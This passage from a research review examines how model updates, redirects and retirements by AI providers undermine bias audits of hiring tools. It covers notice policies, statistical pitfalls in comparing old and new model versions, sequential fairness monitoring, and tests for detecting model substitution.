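On October 29, 2026, Facchini collected the public documents, policies and terms of six firms and coded 43 passages about how they change and retire models. The firms were the model providers OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and Together AI, which hosts other companies' models. The table shows how much notice five of them say they will give before retiring a model, and what happened to a model in Facchini's study.

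| Firm | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones, about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, with shutdown set for January 14, 2027 |
| Google | None for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models, 1 month for others | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
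| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available, with no retirement before September 1, 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days if it redirects requests to another model | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn from the shared service on May 14, 2026; only the removal date is documented |

Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the notice given for two models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. Both companies gave three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say whether either applied. Two cases are too few to show how often firms miss their own targets, but they do show that a vendor can't safely schedule an audit around the stated period.

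Customers would have trouble enforcing these periods, because Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a fixed notice period before a model changes. Every contract reserved the firm's right to change or discontinue the service. Google may discontinue an API at any time without liability, and Mistral promises "reasonable" notice without giving a number of days. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, so it could change the promise. Customers can usually leave, but leaving doesn't help an employer that needs the audited model to stay available.

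A vendor's exposure to model changes depends partly on the name it uses to request the model. Four of the six firms offer general names, or aliases, which they redirect to newer models over time. Mistral warns that users of an alias may be affected without notice. Four firms also offer fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model behind a fixed name will stay the same, but its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

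Requesting a fixed version therefore protects against some product drift but not version drift. This matters for rules that require a new audit after a change, because a vendor can't follow them if nobody tells it when the change happened. Facchini found dates for retirements and redirects, but not for most changes in how a firm serves an unchanged model. OpenAI says only that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

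A model can also become temporarily unavailable, as Anthropic's Fable models were from June 12 to July 1, 2026. A hiring tool that replaced one of them with another model during those 19 days would have assessed applicants with a model that its last audit may not have covered.

These findings come from one researcher, who coded the passages with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private contracts, but a small hiring vendor probably has to accept the public terms.

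### The costs of auditing too often or too rarely

Even six months' notice may be too short for an audit based on real applicants. Reliably detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% takes about 385 people in each group. An employer with 50 male and 50 female applicants a month would need almost eight months to reach that number, and couldn't start counting until the new model was scoring applicants. Testing with made-up CVs is quicker, but they may not resemble real applicants' CVs.

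A full independent audit after every change would be expensive and would produce false alarms, and many audits would find nothing new. If an auditor tests an unchanged, fair tool every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Repeating a quick automated test is much cheaper than an independent audit, so a rule could require the test after each known change and a full audit only if the result moves by more than a set amount.

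Schnurr objects to broad triggers for a different reason. If every improvement leads to a new assessment, a provider may put off improving its system, which could harm the people the rules are meant to protect. A vendor that finds its tool underrates older applicants should be able to correct it quickly. The FDA's approach has the same weakness when a manufacturer discovers a bias it hadn't anticipated, since a correction outside the plan may need a new submission.

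Narrow triggers give companies a reason to call their changes minor. The incentive is strong in the EU, where an older system can lose its exemption from the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly. The vendor is the first to decide whether its own update is significant, and an authority could later disagree only if it learned about the update. Colorado now requires developers to notify deployers of important updates, which partly addresses this problem, but developers still judge which updates qualify.

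Facchini argues for linking new audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval, and proposes that a retirement notice could trigger one. For a rented model, this would be a clear improvement on New York's rule, under which the employer in the earlier example could wait 105 days after the shutdown. But dropping the annual limit altogether would be risky, because a model provider may not announce a change, and the applicants may change while the model stays the same. An annual audit would at least limit how long either could go unnoticed.

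## How can an auditor tell whether an update changed a disparity?

An auditor can score the same people with the old and new versions of a model and compare the gaps between groups. This separates the effect of the update from a change in who applied, which two audits done a year apart can't do. In a small sample, chance can still make a harmful update look harmless or even beneficial.

### Scoring the same people with both models

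Ceross and Zhu study this comparison for models that a company updates repeatedly. The auditor keeps a frozen copy of the original model, as Davis and colleagues did in their study of surgery predictions. In each reporting period, such as a quarter, the auditor collects new cases with known outcomes and scores them with both the frozen model and the current version. The company must not have used these cases to train the model or to decide when to update it, because a model can look unusually good on data that influenced its development.

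For each model, the auditor calculates the gap between two groups' true-positive rates. The effect of updating is then:

```
D = (100 / T) × Σ ( |g_u,t| − |g_f,t| )
```

- T is the number of periods, and t stands for one of them.
- g_u,t is the updated model's gap in period t, meaning one group's rate minus the other's.
- g_f,t is the frozen model's gap in the same period.
- The vertical bars keep the size of a gap and ignore which group is ahead.
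- Σ adds up the differences for all the periods, and 100 converts the result to percentage points.

A negative D means updating made the average gap smaller. Suppose the frozen model has a gap of 10 points in each of two quarters. The company updates its model after the first quarter, and the new version has a gap of 4. The differences are 0 and −6, so D is −3. The auditor repeats the calculation for false-positive rates.

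D covers the whole history, so it may not reflect the current state of the model. If the updated model's gap was 4 points narrower than the original's in each of the first five quarters and 4 points wider in each of the next five, D would be zero, even though the current model is worse than the original.

Testing both models on the same people can greatly reduce the number of people an auditor needs. Suppose an update lowers the share of qualified women whom a tool recommends from 50% to 45%. With separate samples, an auditor would need about 1,565 qualified women per model for an 80% chance of a significant result on the usual z-test. If both models score the same women and give different results for 10% of them, about 310 women are enough.

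The reduction in variance is less dependable when the auditor compares gaps. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, agreement between the two models' predictions cut the variance of the estimate by about half if both models favoured the same group, but raised it by about half if the update had reversed which group was ahead.

### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

Suppose a model treats two groups identically. In a sample, one group will usually come out slightly ahead by chance. If the first group is ahead by 2 points in one audit and behind by 2 in the next, the signed gaps average zero, which is the true gap, but the absolute gaps average 2. Absolute gaps are therefore too large on average, especially when the true gap and the sample are both small.

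Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes this error only if both gaps are inflated by the same amount. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. The updated model has a rate of 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the true increase in the gap is 5 points. Each period's audit includes 500 truly positive people from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger one:

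```
average measured gap, frozen model   = 0 + 1.99 = 1.99
average measured gap, updated model  = 5 + 0.04 = 5.04
average measured change              = 5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05
```

The updated model's gap is barely inflated because a 5-point gap rarely changes direction by luck in a sample of this size. The frozen model's gap is inflated by about 2 points, so the auditor subtracts too much. The error is worse in smaller samples:

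| Truly positive people per period (smaller group, larger group) | Inflation of the frozen model's gap | Inflation of the updated model's gap | Average estimate of the 5-point increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | 0.86 |
| 100, 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 500, 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 3.05 |

By the same arithmetic, an auditor would underestimate the improvement if an update removed a 5-point gap.

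Auditing more periods doesn't reduce this error, but larger samples within each period do. With ten periods instead of one, the spread of the estimates shrinks to 32% of its original width, but they still centre on 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in a wrong number. An auditor could also average the gaps before taking the absolute value, so that gaps due to chance in opposite directions cancel out. But real gaps would cancel too, and a model that favoured men in spring and women in autumn could appear fair.

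The problem is older than the study of model updates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common ways of summarising disparities across many groups have the same upward error. For the variance of a model's performance across groups, they give its exact size:

```
expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance
```

In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, with 50 people per group. The true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The measured accuracies of the best and worst groups would usually be more than 25 points apart. An auditor who reported only that range would make a model that is equally accurate for every group look very unfair.

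Lum and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting the average sampling variance. They also found that the bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the audit data, adds random variation of its own. When the groups were really equal, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value of zero, even with the correction. After a second correction for the added variation, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

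Another test used a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. Without the corrections, its true-positive rate seemed to vary significantly by race and age. With both corrections, the data were compatible with no variation. One racial category made up only 0.9% of the test data, or about 130 people, and a true-positive rate uses only the high earners among them.

Inflated disparities can lead a company to adjust a model that needs no adjustment and make it less accurate for everyone. Leaving out small groups, as New York's rules allow, reduces the inflation, but then nobody checks how the system treats those people.

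### How large a change matters?

An update almost never leaves a gap exactly the same, so the auditor needs a decision margin, the smallest change worth reporting. Ceross and Zhu use 0.5 percentage points as an illustration. The auditor calculates a 95% interval for D and reaches one of four verdicts:

- Reduction, if the whole interval is below −0.5.
- Increase, if the whole interval is above +0.5.
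- No change beyond the margin, if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5.
- Inconclusive, in every other case.

The margin applies to the change in the gap, not to the gap that remains after the update. A model with a 20-point gap before and after an update would get the third verdict, even if a 20-point gap is unacceptable.

A wider margin doesn't necessarily make verdicts more trustworthy. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, widening the margin from 0.1 to 1 point reduced wrong verdicts from 53 to 33. But correct verdicts fell by a larger proportion, so the share of verdicts that were wrong rose from 9.2% to 11.8%. A company that chose its margin after seeing the results could often get the verdict it wanted. Ceross and Zhu recommend fixing the margin beforehand, based on how much harm the errors do and what the affected people think.

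### Same data, different interval, different verdict

The choice of interval can matter as much as the choice of margin. Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories of a model that a company updates on a fixed schedule over ten periods. They audited each history 100 times, with 1,250 new people per period. Because they built the simulation, they could calculate the true D for each history and check every verdict against it.

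They compared two standard intervals, both calculated from the same 10,000 bootstrap samples. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap results. The basic interval is its mirror image around the auditor's estimate, so it has the same width but can sit in a different place. These are the results for true-positive rates, with a margin of 0.5 points:

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
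|---|---|---|
| Coverage (intervals that contain the true D) | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| Wrong verdicts of "reduction" | 0 | 13 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Wrong verdicts as a share of all verdicts reached | 3.7% | 10.3% |

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Switching to the basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts, but about one in ten of its verdicts were wrong. A third method, which used smaller bootstrap samples, gave 508 correct verdicts and 64 wrong ones. Twenty of the wrong verdicts were false reductions, and in eight of those the gap had grown by more than half a point.

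One audit illustrates how this happens. The true change was an increase of 2.12 points, but by bad luck the auditor's estimate was −1.90:

```
percentile interval:  −3.20 to 1.59    → inconclusive
basic interval:       −5.40 to −0.60   → reduction
```

Neither interval contains the true value, but only the basic interval would lead the auditor to reassure the company. The researchers picked this case because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. When they increased the bootstrap samples to five million, the end of the basic interval moved to within a hundredth of a point of the margin, too close for them to decide the verdict.

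The basic interval is sometimes a safer choice than the percentile interval. In the earlier example with a true increase of 5 points, the percentile interval contained the true value in only 12% of 2,000 audits with the largest samples, compared with 69% for the basic interval. The basic interval also gave 1,808 correct verdicts, compared with 1,161 for the percentile interval, and neither gave a wrong one. Ceross and Zhu count coverage and correct verdicts separately because an interval can miss the size of a change and still get its direction right.

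They also tested a method that guarantees at least 95% coverage under its assumptions. With 1,250 people per period, its intervals were so wide that the result was always inconclusive when the model had changed. An auditor therefore has to choose a method before looking at the results, as with the margin, and justify it for the particular comparison.

### Why most audits were inconclusive

With the percentile interval, 96% of the audits were inconclusive. The smaller group made up only a fifth of the 1,250-person sample, and a true-positive rate uses only the people who are truly positive. In the audit with the unlucky estimate, that left between 100 and 128 people from the smaller group in each period.

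The share of audits that reached a correct verdict rose slowly with sample size, from 4% with 1,250 people per period to 30% with 5,000 and 57% with 20,000 (200,000 people over the ten periods). Verdicts on false-positive rates were easier to reach, with 67% correct at the smallest sample size. Part of the difficulty comes from changes whose size is close to the margin. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* found the same problem in audits of a single model, which needed many samples and could end without a verdict when the true gap was close to the tolerance.

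An inconclusive result is easy to misreport as "no evidence of increased bias". *KAISEN* lists three possible reasons for a clean result: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The printed output can look the same in all three cases. Explicitly reporting a result as "inconclusive" at least makes clear that the group may have been too small. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, reported an inconclusive result when one measure of performance differed by 0.06 between the best and worst groups. The gap exceeded the framework's limit of 0.05, but one group had only about 82 people and the uncertainty interval extended to both sides of the limit.

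### A smaller gap can mean that someone lost

Even a correct verdict of "reduction" may not be good news. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of qualified men and 65% of qualified women, and an update lowers the men's rate to 70%:

| | Qualified men recommended | Qualified women recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| After the update | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

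The gap has shrunk by 10 points without helping a single woman.

Ceross and Zhu found a related case in census data from 29 American states, using models that predict whether someone is employed. Updating on a fixed schedule reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than under the frozen model. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.53 points and the rate for Black people was 1.06 points higher. These figures describe only the records in the study and have no uncertainty intervals, so they aren't estimates for the country.

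Publishing each group's rates under both models beside D would prevent this misunderstanding.

### Would a second audit reach the same verdict?

*VFR-Audit* (Joy, Vo and Chua, 2026) studies the reliability of audit verdicts on predictions of how long patients will stay in hospital. Ceross and Zhu describe three of its checks: drawing new samples from the audit data, changing the size of the audit, and evaluating patients grouped by hospital. A verdict that often flips under these checks is unreliable.

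A verdict that recurs can still be wrong, because every repetition may share the same error. In the example where auditors measure a 5-point increase as 3.05 on average, auditing more periods would make the estimates agree more closely without making them more accurate. Ceross and Zhu could detect such errors because they knew the truth in their simulations. An auditor of a real system doesn't know the truth and can test only whether the verdict is stable.

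An audit's verdict can also change because of how a computer runs the model. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the models, records and audit code fixed and changed only the arithmetic precision or the serving setup. Small changes in arithmetic had little effect on verdicts, though they changed which individuals were selected. One setting changed 41 of a language model's decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, often for different people.

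Lower numerical precision, which companies use to make models cheaper to run, mattered more. The researchers used Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters, to predict whether people were employed, and allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the sexes. The gap in selection rates was 5.67 points at high precision, which failed, and 4.17 points at 8-bit precision, which passed. But the 8-bit version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. It failed on selection rates when the researchers made it select as many people as the original, so the earlier pass doesn't show that it was fairer.

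The only verdicts that changed were those whose intervals included the pass mark. Among three smaller models, the coarser settings changed 6 of these 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it held when they tested the Mistral model with a rule fixed in advance. In that test, 2 of the 5 verdicts whose intervals included the pass mark changed, and none of the other 15 did. Auditors may therefore be able to use well-constructed intervals to identify which verdicts a change in serving could overturn.

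### How many people does a small group need?

The best case in the earlier table of inflated gaps, where the average estimate was still 2 points too low, required 500 truly positive people from the smaller group in every period. If half of each group is truly positive, the total depends on the group's share of applicants:

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Applicants needed per period |
|---|---|
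| 20% | 5,000 |
| 8% | 12,500 |
| 2% | 50,000 |

Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job. Samples that are adequate for other purposes can also be far too small for comparing groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a kidney injury data set in which 8% of patients are Black and 2% are Asian. A standard formula gives a minimum of 511 patients for building a prediction model, but a random sample of that size would contain only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. A change in one Asian patient's result would then move the group's rate by almost 8 percentage points.

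*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness adjustments to a vendor's early warning system, includes a group of 42 people of unknown gender. The system's true-positive rate for them was 67%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 88%. One adjustment raised the rate to 72%. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 were truly positive, so the increase represents one more person correctly flagged, from 12 to 13. The same adjustment raised the number of people wrongly flagged from 3 to 10.

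Inspecting a model's internals is unlikely to make up for people missing from the audit data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the accuracy of a fairness estimate depends more on data and computing power than on access to the model. Their evidence comes from small classifiers trained on artificial data.

### From simulated models to rented ones

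Ceross and Zhu simulated repeated audits using simple statistical models and two groups of computer-generated people. They showed that a standard method can mislead, but not how often this happens in real audits. They also held each history of updates fixed, so they can't say whether a company's updating policy will increase bias in future. The simulations left out complications found in real data, such as people who apply twice, outcomes that arrive late, and decisions that affect the outcomes an auditor later sees.

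Employers rarely learn whether rejected applicants were qualified, so an auditor of a hiring tool would usually have to compare the two models' selection rates instead. The absolute gaps would be inflated for the same reason.

With language models, counting changed answers can also miss a bias hidden in the noise floor. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors* that for a yes-or-no decision, a real difference between groups adds only its square to the rate of changed answers, so a 10-point difference adds 1 point (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). They recommend a signed test, which compares how often answers change in each direction. An auditor comparing two language models would need to run such a test on each.

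All of this requires access to the old model. An employer that rents a model can't keep a frozen copy, and once the provider retires it, nobody outside the provider can use it to score new applicants. If the auditor saved the old model's answers, they can still compare the two models by having the new one score the same past applicants. But if the vendor used those cases to choose or adjust the new model, the comparison will probably make the update look better than it is.

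## What could keep audit evidence valid between updates?

No method can yet keep an audit result valid through every change to an AI system, but several could show much sooner that a result is out of date. An auditor can compare an old model with its replacement only after learning of the replacement. Researchers have proposed four ways to manage the time before then: allow only updates that preserve the audited result, monitor decisions continuously, check which model is answering, and audit a family of models instead of a single one.

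### Allowing only updates that preserve the result

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which new models a company could adopt without changing its statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The company gives the auditor a sample of people and the current model's decision about each of them. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works.
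2. The company declares the class of models it might switch to, such as random forests of a certain size.
3. The auditor runs models from this class on the same people and estimates the gap that each would produce.
4. The auditor keeps the models whose gap is within a set tolerance of the current one.

In principle, a company could switch to any model on an auditor's list of suitable models without a new audit. Ajarra and Basu call a class of models weakly auditable if an auditor with a limited sample can reliably find one suitable model in it, and strongly auditable if the auditor can find all the suitable models and exclude all the others. Strong auditability requires more data but is more useful to a company, which could pick the most accurate model on the list.

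The amount of data depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension (SP stands for statistical parity), which measures how many different patterns of unequal treatment a class of models can produce. For example, models that draw a straight line through a chart of applicants and accept everyone on one side can accept or reject two women and one man in eight different combinations. These produce only five distinct patterns, because accepting everyone and accepting no one both give a gap of zero between women's and men's acceptance rates, and accepting only the first woman gives the same gap as accepting only the second. An auditor has fewer patterns to tell apart than someone trying to reconstruct the model, so Ajarra and Basu conclude that auditing parity needs less information than learning how the model decides.

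The sample can still be very large. It grows in proportion to the SP dimension, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, the paper's formula gives about 86,000 decisions. This is a worst-case figure, and real audits might need far fewer.

In their experiments, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on either the COMPAS data or school students' results, then replaced it with a small neural network or a random forest. As the sample grew, the estimated share of candidates that preserved the gap approached the true share. It is less clear how accurately they estimated the gaps themselves. They write that the error stayed below their tolerance of half a percentage point, but their results for 1,000 samples list errors of 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the student data.

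The main objection is that the company has to declare its possible updates in advance. A bank that trains its own credit models could do this, but a vendor that rents its model can't, for the same reason it would struggle to write an FDA-style change plan. Ajarra and Basu suggest language models as a future use but didn't test any.

Preserving the gap also guarantees less than it seems to. Their definition ignores which group is ahead, and it uses the difference between selection rates, not the ratio. All three of these models would count as equivalent:

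| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 (women) |
| Possible update | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 (women) |
| Another possible update | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0.89 (men) |

The first update would put the tool well below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor could require a new model to preserve the ratio, its direction and the error rates as well, but fewer models would then qualify.

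### Monitoring decisions as they happen

If a tool starts recommending fewer women, monitoring its decisions will eventually reveal the change, whatever the cause, and nobody has to predict the update. But frequent checks with an ordinary significance test produce false alarms. For a fair tool tested at the 5% level, moving from monthly to weekly tests of new decisions raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year from 46% to 93%. If the auditor retests all the data collected so far, the risk rises more slowly, still reaching about 19% after ten tests and 25% after 20.

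One correction is to halve the permitted risk with every test. This keeps the total risk below 5%, but the tenth test needs a p-value below 0.00005, so a bias that appears late is very hard to detect.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a method designed for constant checking. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the tool is fair. Each round uses one new decision from each group:

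```
new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (man's result − woman's result))
```

Each result is 1 if the tool selects the person and 0 if it doesn't, so with a bet of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the tool selects only the man, shrinks by 20% when it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the auditor's gains and losses balance on average. Wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check wealth after every pair of decisions and raise an alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

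If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, wealth typically grows by about 2% per pair and reaches 20 after about 150 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know which way to bet, so the method bases each bet on the results so far.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeated ordinary tests occasionally detected unfairness sooner, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The betting method was usually faster than tests corrected for repeated use. It also kept its false-alarm rate within the limit when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

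The method has some limits:

- Small gaps take much longer to detect. Halving the gap makes the wait roughly four times as long.
- A gap that opens and later closes may go unnoticed.
- With enough data, the basic version will flag any gap, however trivial. Chugg and colleagues therefore offer a version that raises an alarm only if the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.
- An alarm doesn't reveal whether the model or the applicants changed.

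A vendor with many customers also has to decide how to combine its results. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) sets up a separate bet for each stream of data, such as a job or an employer. If a vendor runs 100 bets, one per job, and every job is fair, it should expect up to five false alarms. The vendor could instead raise an alarm only when the average wealth across all the jobs reaches 20. But if only one job has a biased tool, that job's wealth may have to reach about 2,000, which in the earlier example would take about 375 pairs instead of 150.

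### Monitoring what decisions do to people

Selection rates don't show how decisions affect people later. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) built monitors that update an estimate of these effects after every event. In their lending example, the monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. It relies on a known rule for how each event changes the average. For example, if a borrower from a group of 10,000 repays a loan and gains one point, the group's average rises by 1/10,000 of a point. The monitor adds up these changes so that it can use old observations to estimate the current average.

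The monitor's estimates tracked the true gap closely in simulations, and each update took about 3 microseconds. A one-off audit could easily misjudge one of the simulated lenders. This lender approved creditworthy people from both groups at equal rates, but over time the groups' credit scores became less equal than under a lender that only pursued profit. Loans that people can't repay lower their scores, so more lending can leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

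These monitors are meant to be right with a set probability, such as 95%, at any given moment. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that such a monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some moment if it runs for long enough. A stricter kind has a 95% chance of never being wrong during the whole run. A regulator that planned to fine a company for any breach would need the stricter guarantee.

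Cano and colleagues also show that no monitor can determine a system's long-run fairness without assumptions about how the system changes. A system can behave one way for any length of time and then switch, as when its model is replaced without notice. A monitor can detect the effects of such a replacement but can't rule one out in advance.

A simple running average needs no such assumptions, but it reacts slowly to a new model because it still includes the old model's decisions.

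### When outcomes or group data are missing

Chugg and colleagues' method also works for error rates, but only if people's true outcomes are known. Henzinger and colleagues assume that outcomes arrive along with decisions, but acknowledge that they may lag in practice. If a lender needs a year to learn whether borrowers repay and replaces its model every year, its complete error rates will always describe a model it no longer uses. Selection rates are available immediately, so they can give an earlier warning. However, they may also change because more qualified people apply.

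Monitoring also requires data on which group each person belongs to. Race was missing for about 60% of pymetrics applicants, and the mix of people who disclose such information can change over time. Suppose a tool selects 60% of women with degrees and 40% of women without them. If half of the women who state their sex have degrees, the measured selection rate for women is 50%. If the application form changes and only a fifth of the women who then state their sex have degrees, the measured rate drops to 44%, even though the tool treats everyone as before.

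Privacy rules may be less of an obstacle to monitoring than to ordinary audits. A betting test needs only a few running totals, so an employer could update them and then delete each person's demographic data. But nobody could later recheck the result or correct it for a change in who answered.

A vendor could avoid both gaps by sending its tool a few pairs of made-up CVs every day, with each pair differing only in the name, and applying a betting test to the differences in how the tool rates them. The vendor chooses the names, so it knows which group each one suggests, and it doesn't need data on job performance. The test measures only the effect of the name and can't detect a change in the real applicants.

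### Checking which model is answering

A version record is the simplest way for an employer to check whether the audited model is still in use. Facchini proposes that every response name the model the customer requested and the model that answered, and include a fingerprint of the provider's setup. Auditors should also save the exact prompt and the rules for recording outcomes, so they can rule out a change in their own test.

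Google disclosed its October 2026 redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash in a changelog. A version record in each response would have alerted customers who never read the changelog. But some changes may not appear in such a record. In Facchini's 2026 tests, the requested and returned model names matched in every call, including those to Claude Fable 5.1, whose preference for elite universities grew within five weeks. Customers couldn't tell from the names whether Anthropic had changed how it served the model. A version record is also reliable only if the provider reports it honestly.

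Customers can test for some changes themselves by comparing a model's answers with an earlier or trusted set. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared continuations of short texts from 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models with those from the weights Meta had released. Eleven services gave significantly different answers, and some differed more than a different model would have.

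Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a cheaper test for model changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x", recorded these values for one token of output, and checked whether the averages had changed. They monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

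In laboratory experiments, researchers made mostly subtle changes, such as brief extra training, to five small models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, their test for detecting changes rated the changed one as more suspicious 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the method of Gao and colleagues.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's ordinary answers. The model is asked to pick at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. If a model chose the number 7 in 30 of 50 answers on the day of an audit and in 14 of 50 a month later, z would be about 3.2, which is strong evidence of a change. The full test combines five such questions.

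| | Gao and colleagues | Chauvin and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test compares | Continuations of 20–25 prompts | Probabilities for one token | Choices in five simple questions |
| Cost | Under $1 per test | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.003–0.048 per test of 250 requests |
| Real services or models tested | 31 Llama services in 2024 | 189 services in 2025 | 16 models in 2026 |
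| Main limit | Often misses subtle changes | Only 23% of services on OpenRouter, a large gateway, return the probabilities | Needs a trusted set of answers |

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of the 16 models with another and report high detection rates. The 16 include recent commercial models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so cheap identity tests work at the scale of current models. They designed the test to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, using the provider's own service as the trusted reference. An auditor who wants to catch a change by the provider itself would have to store a set of answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies this comparison for ordinary customers, who can't see inside the model.

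Secret model substitution seems to happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. A hiring vendor that bought access from such a reseller could be using a model its auditor never tested.

A model's answers can change without its bias changing. Miao and colleagues found that small changes in settings made some models fail a test for model changes even though the models were the same. Passing doesn't prove that a model is unchanged either, because its answers may have changed on questions outside the test. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Frequent tests also need a strict threshold, because a year of hourly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, would produce about 438 false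 alarms.

These tests are therefore better used to decide when to run a new bias test than to replace one. Vendors are best placed to run them, since an outside auditor may be able to send CVs to a hiring tool but not questions to the model inside it.

### Proving that the model is the same

Cryptography could in principle provide stronger evidence. On the day of the audit, the provider would publish a hash of the model's weights, a short code that doesn't reveal the weights but would almost certainly change if any of them changed. The provider would also have to prove that each later answer came from weights with the same hash, because publishing the hash alone doesn't establish which model is answering.

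A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check the calculation behind an answer without seeing the model's weights. Producing the proof takes much more computing than producing the answer, so a provider might prove only a random sample of answers. Alternatively, a secure chip could sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. This takes less computing, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

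Either method needs the model provider's cooperation. The proof would have to cover the system prompt, safety filters and numerical precision as well as the weights. Even a complete proof wouldn't show that an old audit still applies to new applicants.

The statistical tests that Miao and colleagues ran on 16 current models can show that two services answer alike, but they can't prove that the services run the same weights.

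### Auditing a family of models

Because individual models are short-lived, Facchini suggests auditing a class of them, such as all the successive models from one provider. If every model in the class has the same bias, the finding remains useful after any one of them is retired. The elite premium in Facchini's study was consistent across models.

That consistency is partly a result of Facchini's selection criteria, one of which was that the effect should be present in all the models. Other biases, such as GPT-4.1's preference for French names, may be less stable.

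Even a bias that always has the same direction can vary greatly in size. Across the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, the average elite premium was 0.49 standard deviations. The reported variation implies that about 95% of similar combinations would fall between 0.07 and 0.91, though this range is rough because it treats the combinations as independent. The class result is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next model's premium, which will probably favour elite founders but could be negligible or very large.

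For legal compliance, the size of a bias often matters more than its direction. Both DeepSeek models favoured founders from elite universities, but the older one had an impact ratio of 0.89 and the newer one 0.63. Only the older model would have passed a four-fifths test, if that rule applied to universities. A class audit therefore can't certify a new model, but an auditor can use it to decide which biases to look for first. It also gives a regulator good reason to assume that a new model has a known bias until a test shows otherwise.

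Facchini would combine class audits with new audits after each change. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint would trigger a new audit. Contracts would guarantee notice and a stable version. Unannounced changes would still not trigger an audit, though identity tests could reveal some of them.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who must cooperate | What the auditor needs | Changes it can catch | Changes it can miss |
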